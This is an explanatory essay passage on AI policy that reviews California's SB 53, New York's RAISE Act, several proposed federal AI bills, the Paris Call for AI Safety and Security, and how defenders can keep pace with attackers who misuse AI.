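Extortion, murder and coups are already crimes, so legislators have concentrated on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.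 The maximum fine for a first violation will be $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

These laws mainly address misuse on a very large scale. As signed in 2025, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, with eight victims dead and 27 wounded, falls below that threshold. The whistleblower protections may matter most against malicious individuals, since colleagues are best placed to notice an executive using the company's models for himself.

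Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three larger proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability seems aimed at unintended behaviour, and it is less clear that it would apply when a user deliberately directs a model to commit a crime.

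Approval before release would matter most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. But an American regulator can't stop a foreign developer from publishing one. The two DNA bills would do more to hinder the technician, because he has to buy his materials somewhere, whichever country his model came from.

Kapoor and Narayanan recount that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The version that eventually passed covers only people who knowingly aid a crime. Applied to AI, the same principle would cover someone who knowingly adapts a model for a poisoner, but not a researcher who publishes the model for everyone.

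### Agreements between countries

Extortion and epidemics cross borders easily, but the agreements meant to deal with them are still weak. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

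Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Even the modest promise to share alerts will be hard to keep. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

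Misuse by individuals may be one of the easier subjects for rival governments to agree on, because neither the United States nor China would gain from a plague released by an unknown attacker. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether the two governments could coordinate on such misuse. An agreement to stop coups would be much harder to reach, because governments sometimes welcome coups in rival countries.

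### When the attacker stays ahead

Toner admits that her strategy could fail if the buffer is too short, the defences are too hard to build, or several new threats arrive at once. The White House issued its DNA screening policy 15 months after the deadline, and full enforcement will begin only in October 2027, 11 months after the policy was issued. Open-weight models, by contrast, have recently taken between three and ten months to catch up with closed ones. A government that waits for a dangerous capability to appear before it starts building defences will usually finish too late.

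Software defenders can recover from an early disadvantage because developers can write a fix in days, and one fix protects millions of computers. Biological defences take longer, since a vaccine needs trials and factories, and an epidemic can spread around the world in the meantime. Bostrom warns that for some technologies attackers may keep the advantage permanently. For others their advantage may last several years, during which spending on resilience would reduce deaths without preventing the attack. Toner's modest restrictions are most valuable in that situation, because each month of delay gives defenders time they can't get any other way.
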